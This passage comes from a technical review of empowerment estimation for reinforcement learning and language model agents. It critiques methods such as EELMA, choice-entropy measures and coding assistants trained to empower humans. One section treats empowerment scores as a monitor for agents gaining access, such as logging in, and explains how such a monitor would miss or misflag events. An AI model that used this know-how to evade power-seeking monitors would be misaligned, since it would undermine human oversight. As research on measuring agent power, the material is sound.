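Using variance took longer than using the count, but it nearly always freed the person. In a second experiment, 20 people steered a simulated lunar lander with help from a trained copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the variance of ten random runs, and 17% of the time when it didn't. When Du and colleagues gave the variance too much weight, the copilot overrode the person and hovered. Variance can therefore be a useful training signal, but these results don't show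 how closely it follows empowerment.

### Entropy and choice

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) also trained assistants and used three measures of how much choice another agent has. Discrete choice is the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps under its own policy. Entropic choice is the entropy of the agent's state after $n$ steps under that policy, which is never more than the logarithm of discrete choice. Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action.

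Entropic choice is mutual information without the subtraction of $H(S'|A)$, so it includes variety whether the agent or chance produced it. In a deterministic world that term is zero, and entropic choice equals the mutual information between the agent's plans and the end state. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this empowerment, but it equals the channel capacity only if the agent's policy maximizes that mutual information.

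*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes entropic choice as simpler than effective empowerment because it depends only on the agent's states, not its actions. An observer can therefore estimate it by watching where an agent goes, without a list of its actions or a simulator. But because the measure ignores actions, it can't separate control from luck.

Immediate choice goes further and drops the outcomes. It is correct only if every action leads to its own certain result. On the four example pages, an agent that presses all buttons equally often gets these values, in bits:

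| Page | Log of count | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Logged-in | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advert | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-toss | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For this agent, immediate choice is just the logarithm of the number of buttons. It still worked well in some of the experiments. In a game where two agents must stand on either side of an apple to collect it, the leading agent averaged 55% of the maximum immediate choice and 94% of the maximum reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19% and 4% with a random one. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

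That success may not carry over to other environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which acts most randomly when all its actions are equally good, even if they are all useless. With four useless buttons, its immediate choice is 2 bits, the maximum. If one button is worth 1 and the others 0, with $\beta = 5$, immediate choice falls to 0.17 bits. A helper could therefore raise immediate choice by making the agent's decisions matter less.

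A short horizon caused a different failure. In a grid where the leader's goal lay at the end of a corridor, the helper blocked the entrance, because a dead end has few next states. With a long horizon and enough weight on later steps, it left the entrance clear. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour, so a better entropy estimate would not have prevented the blocking.

The entropy of visited states leaves out even more information, because it pools all the states of a run and ignores where the agent was when it acted. It can also fall when an agent gains an option. An agent that divides its time equally between two pages has an entropy of 1 bit. If a third page opens and the agent spends 90% of its time there and 5% on each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits, although the agent has lost no options. Like a count, entropy ignores how different the states are. Bervoets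 and Gravel note that by this formula a world split equally between two species of fly is as diverse as one split equally between chimpanzees and hippopotamuses.

### Simple statistics against effective empowerment

Song and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict how well language model agents perform. They computed five from the agents' runs and correlated each with discounted reward. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (the same order).

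| Statistic | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of visited states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Unique-state ratio | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Each point is one model in one domain. Effective empowerment has the highest correlation in both columns, but the evidence is weak. With no real association, correlations at least this far from zero (0.39 on 16 points, or 0.71 on six) would each still occur about one time in seven. The points also aren't independent, because the same few models appear in every domain.

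On τ-bench, the unique-state ratio predicted reward almost as strongly as effective empowerment did. With six points, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can be enough to close a gap that small. On WebArena, the ratio was again almost as strong a predictor, but in the opposite direction. The main advantage of effective empowerment in this comparison is that its correlation with reward had the same sign in both environments. Without reward data, an evaluator couldn't know whether a higher unique-state ratio meant higher or lower reward.

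Song and colleagues trace the negative values on τ-bench mainly to the retail domain, where the smaller models' invalid tool calls also made effective empowerment misleading. The pooled correlation partly hides that failure. Suppose a statistic ranks the three airline models correctly, reverses the three retail models, and scores every airline model above every retail model. If every airline reward is also higher than every retail reward, the statistic's pooled correlation with reward is 0.77. Much of the 0.71 may therefore come from one domain being easier than the other.

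### When a count is good enough

A count can replace empowerment if actions have nearly certain results, the search covers every reachable state, and the evaluator has already merged duplicate states. For example, suppose 100 states are reachable and the agent has a plan for each that succeeds 99% of the time. By Fano's inequality, empowerment is then between 6.50 and 6.64 bits. The upper figure is the base-2 logarithm of the count.

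Grids and puzzles usually meet these conditions. A test copy of a website with fixed content can also meet them if the evaluator can reset it and leaves timestamps and request logs out of the state. Repeating some actions from the same starting state will show whether their results vary by chance. Counting the states within three clicks before and after login is then a reasonable measure of how much the login adds to the available options. To identify which options an action removed, comparing the lists of reachable states before and after it is better than comparing their lengths.

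On a live site, a high count of reachable states is weak evidence of high empowerment, because adverts, other users and changing stock can alter the page whatever the agent does. A low count is still informative if it is complete, since empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the count.

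## Estimating empowerment for language model agents in games, websites and tools

Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment from recordings of what a language model agent saw and did, without needing a list of states or the site's transition probabilities. They call their method EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The project's web page, *EELMA* (2025), describes it as a way to measure the POWER of such agents, citing concern that they might seek power. But EELMA estimates effective empowerment, without using reward functions.

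### The EELMA procedure

1. Run the agent many times with varied starting points and goals, and record every observation and action. The goals are only there to make the behaviour varied, and the estimator doesn't use the rewards.
2. Pick a step from a run, and a later observation a random number of steps ahead in the same run. This gives a triple: observation, action, later observation.
3. Pass each of the three texts through a pretrained encoder with LoRA adaptation, and use a small network to reduce the result to 32 numbers.
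4. Score the later observation twice, once with the action and once without, using the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues. For the score with the action, add the action's numbers to those of the present observation.
5. Train all the networks together with InfoNCE on batches of 256 triples, so that each true later observation competes with 255 false ones.
6. For each triple, subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences.

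Suppose a later page scores 2.5 without the action and 3.2 with it. The difference is 0.7 nats, or about 1 bit, so the action made that page about twice as likely as it usually is from the same starting page. Averaging this difference over all triples gives the agent's effective empowerment. Averaging only over triples that share an observation, or an observation and an action, gives a value for one state or one action.

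The subtraction has the weaknesses of any difference of bounds, and it also depends on an arbitrary offset that InfoNCE leaves in the scores, here one for each starting observation and action. If the network adds 5 to every score computed with the action, the difference in step 6 rises by 5. Song and colleagues acknowledge such leftover terms and write that they vanish at the optimum as the number of false candidates goes to infinity. But a shared offset doesn't change the loss at any batch size, so a larger batch doesn't by itself remove it. An evaluator could cancel the offset by subtracting the logarithm of the batch average of $e^{\text{score}}$ from each score, but that would bring back InfoNCE's ceiling.

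EELMA's estimates came close to direct ones in two small games, so the offset was probably small there, but websites offer no such check.

Running the agent takes most of the computing time. Song and colleagues used 800 or 1,600 runs in their game experiments. With Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model they tested, 1,600 runs in a grid took about 24 hours on four A100 GPUs, and 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi took about 12 hours. Training the estimator took about four hours on one A100, and the estimates settled after about 10,000 training steps. The estimates also became stable with about half of the data.

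For WebArena, the reported cost of training the estimator is about 5% of the cost of collecting the runs, which any benchmark test requires anyway. That figure excludes the extra runs with generated goals, which an ordinary benchmark test wouldn't include.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly would take much less computation. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics on the observed transitions, and asked it to score each state. They report that it overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25. However, their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, with 9 or 10 for nearly certain control, while the true averages in these games are between 0.1 and 0.3 bits. The prompt also defined empowerment as a maximum over policies, but they compared the scores with a different quantity. The test therefore shows that such scores aren't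 in bits, but not whether the model ranked the states correctly.

### Results in two text games

In the grid game, the agent reads its own coordinates and those of several boxes, then moves itself or pushes a neighbouring box. Song and colleagues found that effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when they left a way out, and highest when the agent could push the boxes aside. In both games, actions that changed the state scored higher than invalid ones, such as walking into a box.

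In the Tower of Hanoi, positions with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than positions with all disks on one rod, because spreading the disks allows more legal moves. With three rods, an agent has two legal moves if all disks are on one rod and three otherwise. An illegal move leaves everything in place, which adds one more outcome. One-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, in the stacked positions and 2 bits in the others.

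They then changed the agent and kept the game the same. Removing the prompt's instruction to reason step by step in writing before acting had the largest effect. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. An evaluator would have to read the logs to tell whether the agents without this instruction repeated themselves or acted without effect.

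Including the agent's last three responses in the prompt, instead of none, also raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Song and colleagues found that larger models scored higher in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but found no clear trend in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher than cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini. Across all these changes, effective empowerment rose and fell with the agent's average discounted reward.

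Effective empowerment and average reward both fell when Song and colleagues made the puzzles harder, raising the number of boxes in a 4-by-4 grid from four to seven and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five. They measured the fall in empowerment relative to a theoretical maximum, which they computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In the Tower of Hanoi, extra disks don't reduce the number of legal moves, and the share of positions with every disk on one peg, which allow fewer moves, falls from 3 in 27 to 3 in 243. The environment can therefore hardly be the cause there, and the agents made poorer use of the same options. Song and colleagues expect that people who understood the rules would be less affected by the larger puzzles, but they didn't test any people.

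An agent that keeps working towards a goal could in principle exceed this maximum. The maximum was computed from later states sampled by making repeated moves from a starting position, apparently at random. It is therefore the most information a single chosen move can carry about the later state if random moves follow. An agent with a goal also chooses its later moves with that goal in mind, so its first move can carry more information about where it ends up.

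### Results on WebArena and τ-bench

Song and colleagues tested four models in four WebArena domains: an online shop, the shop's administration site, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and a copy of Reddit. The table gives the results for the three OpenAI models. Discounted reward is lower when a success takes more steps.

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Steps per success | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
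|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 17.8 | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 18.4 | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shop | o3 | 15.0% | 21.7 | 0.059 | 0.55 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 17.2 | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 15.2 | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shop administration | o3 | 17.0% | 20.9 | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 19.3 | 0.032 | 0.42 |
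| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 18.3 | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 15.4 | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 21.2 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 13.6 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment in all four domains, but o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, succeeded more often than GPT-4o in three of them. Overall, o3 completed slightly more runs than GPT-4o (99 of 655, against 92), though its average empowerment was much lower (0.42 bits, against 0.59).

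The comparison with GPT-4o-mini fits less well with the idea that empowerment measures capability. GPT-4o-mini completed only 71 runs, yet its average empowerment was also 0.42 bits. On Reddit, o3 succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower empowerment. Retraining the estimator with a different random seed changed individual values by up to about 0.1 bits, so EELMA can't reliably distinguish these two models.

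Across the twelve rows, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward is 0.43, but with the plain success rate it is only 0.10. Song and colleagues attribute o3's lower reward to its longer runs. This explanation fits every domain except GitLab, where o3's successful runs were shorter than GPT-4o's.

An agent's speed may also affect its empowerment estimate. Song and colleagues average effective empowerment over steps, so an agent that often rereads a page before moving on will tend to have a lower average, even if it reaches all its goals. Rereading also lowers its discounted reward, so part of the correlation between empowerment and reward may come from slowness reducing both. An evaluator who cares whether a task gets done, rather than how fast, should therefore compare empowerment with the plain success rate as well.

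Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward within GitLab, Reddit and shop administration. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation is always a multiple of 0.2, so these figures must come from more than four points, such as separate training runs, or from another kind of correlation. They found no clear relationship in the shop, and suggest that the agents there could reach the right pages but reasoned badly about prices. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't test it. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a higher empowerment score on Reddit than its success would suggest because it often left the test site.

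On τ-bench, agents call structured functions, for example to look up a booking. In the airline domain, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had an effective empowerment of 0.59 bits (1.5 billion parameters), 0.71 bits (7 billion) and 0.74 bits (32 billion). Ranking them by discounted reward gave the same order, but three values would match a given order by chance one time in six, so this is weak support on its own. In the retail domain, the order was reversed.

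### The login experiment

Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for moments when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. The task gave no reward for logging in. The standard WebArena prompt includes the address of the page with the passwords, so if they kept that prompt, the page was easy to find.

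GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs, a much smaller sample. For GPT-4o with memory, valid entries scored a mean of 0.268 bits and invalid entries −0.094 bits ($p < 0.001$), averaging within each run and then across runs.

EELMA clearly separates valid from invalid entries, but it's less clear that it does so because valid entries give the agent more control. The true score of an action in a given state is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the later states that follow this action differ from those that follow the agent's usual mix of actions. This divergence can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid entries are on average at least 0.094 bits too low.

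A failed login should not necessarily score near zero. Suppose half of an agent's password entries are right, and the only outcome that counts is whether it is logged in later. If it gets only one try, a right entry and a wrong one both score 1 bit, because each settles whether the agent will be logged in, which had even odds beforehand. If the agent still gets in half the time after a wrong entry, by trying again, the right entry scores 0.42 bits and the wrong one 0.21 bits.

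Another problem with using the score as an alarm is that an action an agent takes with probability $p$ in some state can't have a true score above $\log_2(1/p)$. In this experiment, 244 of 509 password entries were valid, so the limit for a valid entry is about 1.06 bits if we treat all the entries as coming from one state. If the agent got the password right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.07 bits, while a rare wrong entry could score up to 4.3 bits. A monitor that flags high scores would then catch a competent agent's failed logins and miss the successful ones. It would be better to compare the empowerment of the states before and after the login, which comes closer to measuring how much control the login gives.

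Before scores are averaged within runs, valid username entries score 0.448 bits and valid password entries 0.210, which also fits poorly with the idea that the password matters most. Song and colleagues also knew in advance which actions to look at. To show that EELMA can find important actions by itself, they would need to rank all the actions in a run and count how many unimportant ones score as high as a login.

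### Using a language model's own probabilities

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) take a much simpler approach to text in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They train assistants that suggest code as a person writes a program, aiming to raise the person's empowerment rather than the assistant's. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the person has a real choice to make.

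To build the training data, they cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then works out how probable the actual continuation is, one token at a time. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1},\dots,\ell_{n+i} \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) < \eta$$

where $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ is the text so far, $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold they choose. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.99 after one token, 0.94 after two, 0.85 after three and 0.25 after four. At $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80, so it ends after the third token, just before the point where the model is unsure.

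The link to empowerment is a short inequality. Let $A$ be the next token the person writes and $S^+$ the future text. Then

$$I(A;S^+\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S^+,s) \;\le\; H(A\mid s)$$

The effective empowerment of writing a token can't exceed the uncertainty about which token it will be. Ellis and colleagues estimate that uncertainty from the improbability of the one token that came next. If a person's next words are nearly certain, writing them carries almost no information about the future, so the assistant can write them instead. An upper bound suits this purpose because it identifies text that is safe to hand over.

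Text can be hard to predict and still not matter, as with the name of a variable, so the proxy doesn't work in the other direction. The bound doesn't reflect this because the future text usually contains the token the person just wrote. When it does, $H(A\mid S^+,s)$ is zero and the bound is exact, but only because the program text records every action, like the request log in the earlier example. A measure of what the program does when it runs would ignore variable names, but computing it would require much more than token probabilities.

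Predictable text can also be very important. If nearly every programmer accepts an unsafe default setting, the model gives that line a high probability and the assistant learns to write it. Effective empowerment also fails to account for the importance of predictable text.

The formula also measures the model's uncertainty, not the person's. Ellis and colleagues deliberately show the model only the code so far, not the programming problem, so someone who has read the problem may find the next line obvious when the model is uncertain about it. And a single sampled token gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. If the person writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is either 0.15 or 3.3 bits, depending on which token was sampled.

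### How well the assistants did

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models acting as the programmer. The same models had written the programs in the training data, so the data contained no human text. The table gives the share of 554 programming problems solved. Its last column shows the best of the other assistants, which were untrained models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

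| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With the method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first every time, though the fifth row is close to a tie, given standard errors of about two points. The 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline. Compared with the assistants trained on 20-token continuations, the method's average gain is 117% with one simulated programmer and 98% with the other, and only the best single case comes near 192%. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the figure. No comparison includes the simulated programmer working alone,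 so we can tell which assistant did best but not whether any of them helped.

Each of the 18 people in the user study worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order that was hidden from them and from the researcher. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with the method, and the other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens.

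| | With the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

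The preference in the first row has a p-value of 0.015 in a one-sided test and 0.031 in a two-sided test. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$). Ellis and colleagues report $p = 0.0002$ for the acceptance rates. We get about the same value if we treat some 9,700 suggestions as independent, but they came from only 18 people.

People evidently liked the trained assistant, but it also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so we can't tell from the study whether people liked it because it stopped at the right places. Length may also explain the deletions. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the trained assistant and 16% of the text they accepted from the other. A fairer test would compare the trained assistant with one that makes as few suggestions, of the same length, but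 stops at random points.

The threshold also rose from $\eta = 0.32$ in the simulations to $\eta = 4$ in the user study, after a pilot. The higher value allows any continuation with a probability above about 6%, which includes text that is hardly obvious. The user study reports neither an estimate of anyone's empowerment nor whether participants solved more problems. It therefore supports the method as a way to train a pleasant coding assistant, but provides little evidence about how well token probabilities measure empowerment.

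### Other text games and newer models

Outside these two projects, work on language models in text-based games mostly uses other measures. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. They use the word empowerment for something closer to a count of options. An element's empowerment is the number of new elements it is likely to lead to, as predicted by a neural network. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" leads to one.

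Pan and colleagues then estimated how strongly this value affected each player's choices. The effect was near zero for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and stronger for OpenAI's o1 than for people. In 500 turns, o1 discovered an average of 177 elements, compared with 42 for people and 35 for GPT-4o. The strength of the effect measures how much an agent seeks options, whereas EELMA estimates how much influence an agent has. The first measure may be more useful to someone worried about power-seeking, but it requires a value for every option, which a game's fixed rules can provide but a website can't.

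Other researchers measure how much of an environment an agent discovers. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives agents up to 100 steps and no task, and measures the share of preset places, objects and states they find. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before training on tasks and only 18.8% afterwards. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents with a small penalty for invalid actions and for observations they have already seen. Its two environments are the household text game ALFWorld, which always gives the same reply to an impossible action, and the simulated shop WebShop, which returns the same page after an impossible click. Evaluators can use these responses to easily find actions that had no visible effect, but neither paper's measure separates control from chance.

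Nearly all the language models that Song and colleagues measured date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published estimate of effective empowerment for a model released in 2026. Their results are therefore limited evidence about current agents. None of the OpenAI models in the WebArena table succeeded in more than 18% of runs in any domain, and a relationship between empowerment and reward found among agents that mostly fail may not hold for agents that mostly succeed.

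The newest work on estimating empowerment at scale, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use language models, and it estimates capacity rather than effective empowerment. The researchers train an agent in many skills, use the number of distinguishable skills available from a state as an approximate lower bound on empowerment in that state, and train a second policy to seek out states where the bound is high. In a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, that policy learned to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. The game represents each situation with 1,345 numbers, but the researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory, so that a skill for making itself hungrier wouldn't count as empowerment.

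## Finding false readings: noise, small samples, hidden goals and model error

An estimator can return a clearly positive number for an agent that controls nothing. On the advert page of the four-page example, no click affects which of the eight adverts appears, so empowerment is zero. But an evaluator who clicks 40 times and counts the results will estimate it at about half a bit on average. More data fixes this error but not several others, some of which may affect published figures for language model agents.

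### Small samples

If the evaluator presses each of the four buttons ten times, some adverts will follow one button more often than another by luck, and direct estimation counts this luck as influence. Averaging over many such pages doesn't help, because an estimate made from counts is never negative, so there are no errors below zero to cancel the ones above it.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error. With $m$ possible outcomes and $N$ samples, an entropy estimated from counts is too low by about $(m-1)/(2N)$ nats on average. Mutual information equals $H(A)+H(S')-H(A,S')$. The last term has the most possible outcomes, one for each pair of action and later state, so its error outweighs the other two. The estimate is therefore too high by about

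$$\frac{(|A||S'|-1)-(|A|-1)-(|S'|-1)}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{(|A|-1)(|S'|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

where $|A|$ and $|S'|$ are the numbers of actions and later states. For the advert page this gives $3 \times 7/(80\ln 2)$, or 0.38 bits. The formula works well only if every pair has turned up several times. Here 32 pairs share 40 visits, and the exact average is about 0.47 bits. Subtracting 0.38, the correction that Bâ recommends for samples of up to 200, still leaves about 0.09 bits. It takes about 1,500 visits to bring the bias down to 0.01 bits.

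The error matters most when the true value is small. In Bâ's example, a driver's age class carries 0.0097 nats of information about how severe a claim is. With 100 drivers, the bias is 0.03 nats, three times the true value. Song and colleagues also use direct estimates as the reference values for their two text games, and their formula includes no correction. They don't report how often the agent visited each state. A state with four actions, 25 possible later states and 500 visits would have a bias of about 0.10 bits, which is large compared with the mean of 0.134 bits they report for the grid.

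The correction requires the number of possible outcomes, which an evaluator rarely knows. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) notes that counting only the outcomes seen so far gives too low a number, which makes the correction too small. With very sparse data, the correction can also be too large. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports tests on neural networks in which the correction averaged 0.114 bits where the samples repeated often and 3.739 bits where they seldom did. In the second case, one corrected value fell to −3.169 bits. A negative value is impossible, so an evaluator can see that something is wrong, but other standard corrections failed without any visible sign.

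In the extreme case, text never repeats, for example because every page carries a timestamp. The table gives direct estimates, in bits, from pressing each button ten times on the advert page and on the logged-in page, where each button opens its own page.

| Recorded text | Advert page (true value 0) | Logged-in page (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats whenever the state does | about 0.47 | 2 |
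| Every later string is unique | 2 | 2 |
| Every starting string is unique too | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the estimate reflects how unique the text is, not what the buttons do. The bias formula can't correct this. With 40 distinct later strings, it subtracts 2.11 bits, which turns both estimates in the middle row into −0.11.

The evaluator can detect this problem by randomly reassigning the 40 actions among the 40 visits. The middle row still gives 2 bits after this shuffle, so the original 2 bits were not evidence of control. The evaluator can fix the problem by merging strings that describe the same state before estimating anything.

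### Noise outside the agent's control

Suppose the site now adds a random advert $N$ to every page behind the logged-in page. The advert depends on neither the click nor the page, so

$$I(A;S',N)=I(A;S')+I(A;N\mid S')=2+0$$

and empowerment stays at 2 bits. The reachable-state count rises from 4 to 32, and the entropy of the end page rises from 2 to 5 bits. Neither of these measures uses the link between actions and results, so shuffling the actions in the logs leaves both unchanged. That makes shuffling a quick way to recognise a measure that can't tell control from chance.

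Noise also biases estimates of mutual information, because it multiplies the number of outcomes. With 400 clicks on the advert page, the formula gives a bias of 0.04 bits for eight adverts and 0.34 bits for 64. An evaluator can find much of this noise by loading the same page repeatedly without acting and noting what changes. The evaluator can usually exclude the parts that change by themselves, but some, such as the number of items in stock, may also respond to the agent.

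Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, built a much harder test of robustness to noise. Their agent moves through a coloured QR code in which every pixel changes after each action. The images almost never repeat, but the agent still controls its position. Their method found skills measuring 6.1 bits, compared with 5.0 bits for an older method that had access to the true simulator. Freezing the agent's position while the pixels keep changing would create a test in which the true empowerment is zero.

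### Echoes of the last action

If the advert page displayed a line such as "you pressed button 3", the later text would always identify the action. The estimate would rise from 0 to 2 bits and stay there however much data the evaluator collected. That figure would be correct for the recorded text, but the user would have gained control only over that line.

This could happen in published data on browser agents, since the WebArena prompt of Song and colleagues repeats the agent's previous action in a separate field. They say this field is part of each recorded run, but they don't say whether they passed it to the text encoder.

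The echo's effect would be limited, because only the observation exactly one step later repeats a given action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and delays that start at zero, 9% of the sampled pairs are one step apart. If an agent chooses among eight equally likely commands that have no effect, the echo adds about 0.27 bits when each command can occur on only one page. When the same eight commands recur on every page, it adds about 0.04 bits, because the estimator doesn't receive the delay and so can't identify which action the text repeats. The WebArena estimates for the three OpenAI models range from 0.36 to 0.71 bits, so an echo near 0.27 bits would matter.

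The direct test is to delete the field and estimate again. Other echoes are harder to remove. A search box keeps the words the agent typed, and an error message may quote the invalid input. Deleting the whole message could hide a real effect, so replacing the quoted words with a fixed marker is safer.

### Hidden goals

Suppose an evaluator picks left or right with equal odds and tells an agent to go that way. Before moving, the agent announces its direction in a comment field that affects nothing. The announcement predicts the destination perfectly, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But the instruction caused both, and blanking out the comment wouldn't have changed where the agent went. A better estimator would still give 1 bit, because that is the correct mutual information, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as the comment's control over the destination.

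The grid experiments of Song and colleagues may have this fault. Their prompts put the goal in the system message, which the agent receives once. The text for each step gives only the step number and the positions of the agent and the boxes. If that text is what they recorded as the observation, their estimator never received the goal. This is an inference from the prompt layout, and Song and colleagues don't discuss the issue.

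A move in the grid affects the agent's position, but it also reveals where the agent is heading. Suppose a corridor has one possible goal three squares to the left and another three squares to the right, and the agent walks to its goal and stays there. In the logs, its first move perfectly predicts its position ten steps later, which gives 1 bit. If the evaluator instead chose the first move at random and let the agent carry on, the agent would still be at its goal after ten steps, so the first move would carry 0 bits about that position. Comparing the result with direct estimation wouldn't reveal this difference, because both methods use the same recorded states.

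The tool-use benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) raises a similar problem. A language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't read, though the customer may reveal it gradually. A request from several turns ago can then influence both the agent's next tool call and the outcome of the conversation, even though the latest message doesn't mention it. An evaluator who treats only the latest message as the state will credit the tool call with some of the request's effect. Using the whole conversation as the state avoids this, but then few states occur more than once.

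*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a minimal example of the mistake. An outside schedule determines the next state, and the agent's actions have no effect. An evaluator who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action calculates 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives 0.

One test for language model agents takes fairly little compute. At each recorded step, the evaluator gives the model the same full prompt again and saves the action it chooses this time, but doesn't carry it out. These saved actions can't have affected what followed, so if they still predict the later observations, and estimation error can't explain it, the prompt contains something relevant that the recorded state leaves out. In the example, the repeated announcement would score the full 1 bit.

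A positive result shows that the logs can't be used to separate the effect of the action from the influence of the goal. The real action may still have had an effect. For example, a repeated choice to go left would also score 1 bit, even though the real move did take the agent left. Adding the goal to the state only partly solves this, because an agent that always does the same thing for a given goal would then score zero. Separating the action's effect from the goal's influence requires choosing the actions or instructions at random.

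### Errors in a learned simulator

When an evaluator can't run enough trials in the real environment, a learned simulator can supply them, but its errors can distort the estimate. Suppose a simulator of the logged-out page produces a different error message for each of the three buttons that actually open the same page. Empowerment computed in the simulator is then 2 bits instead of 1.

An inaccurate simulator can also make the estimate too low. Salge and colleagues note that uncertainty in the model acts as noise, which lowers the computed value. For example, if a simulator gives the logged-in page's buttons only a 70% success rate, with the errors spread evenly, the result falls from 2 bits to 0.64.

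An agent that seeks the highest estimated empowerment tends to go to states where its simulator overestimates empowerment the most. Suppose 100 states all have a true empowerment of 1 bit, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 bits on average, which is 0.5 bits too high.

Researchers have recognised this risk but have done little to measure it directly. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns that modelling errors may draw an agent to states where its own intervention increases uncertainty. Levy and colleagues note that their training could produce "artificially high" information by treating redundant skills as unique, so they train a fresh model before choosing the size of the skill set.

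Their experiments show how much a poor simulator can worsen the results. They ran the same skill-learning method with the true simulator and with a learned one. The table gives the size of each resulting skill set, converted to bits.

| Environment | True simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
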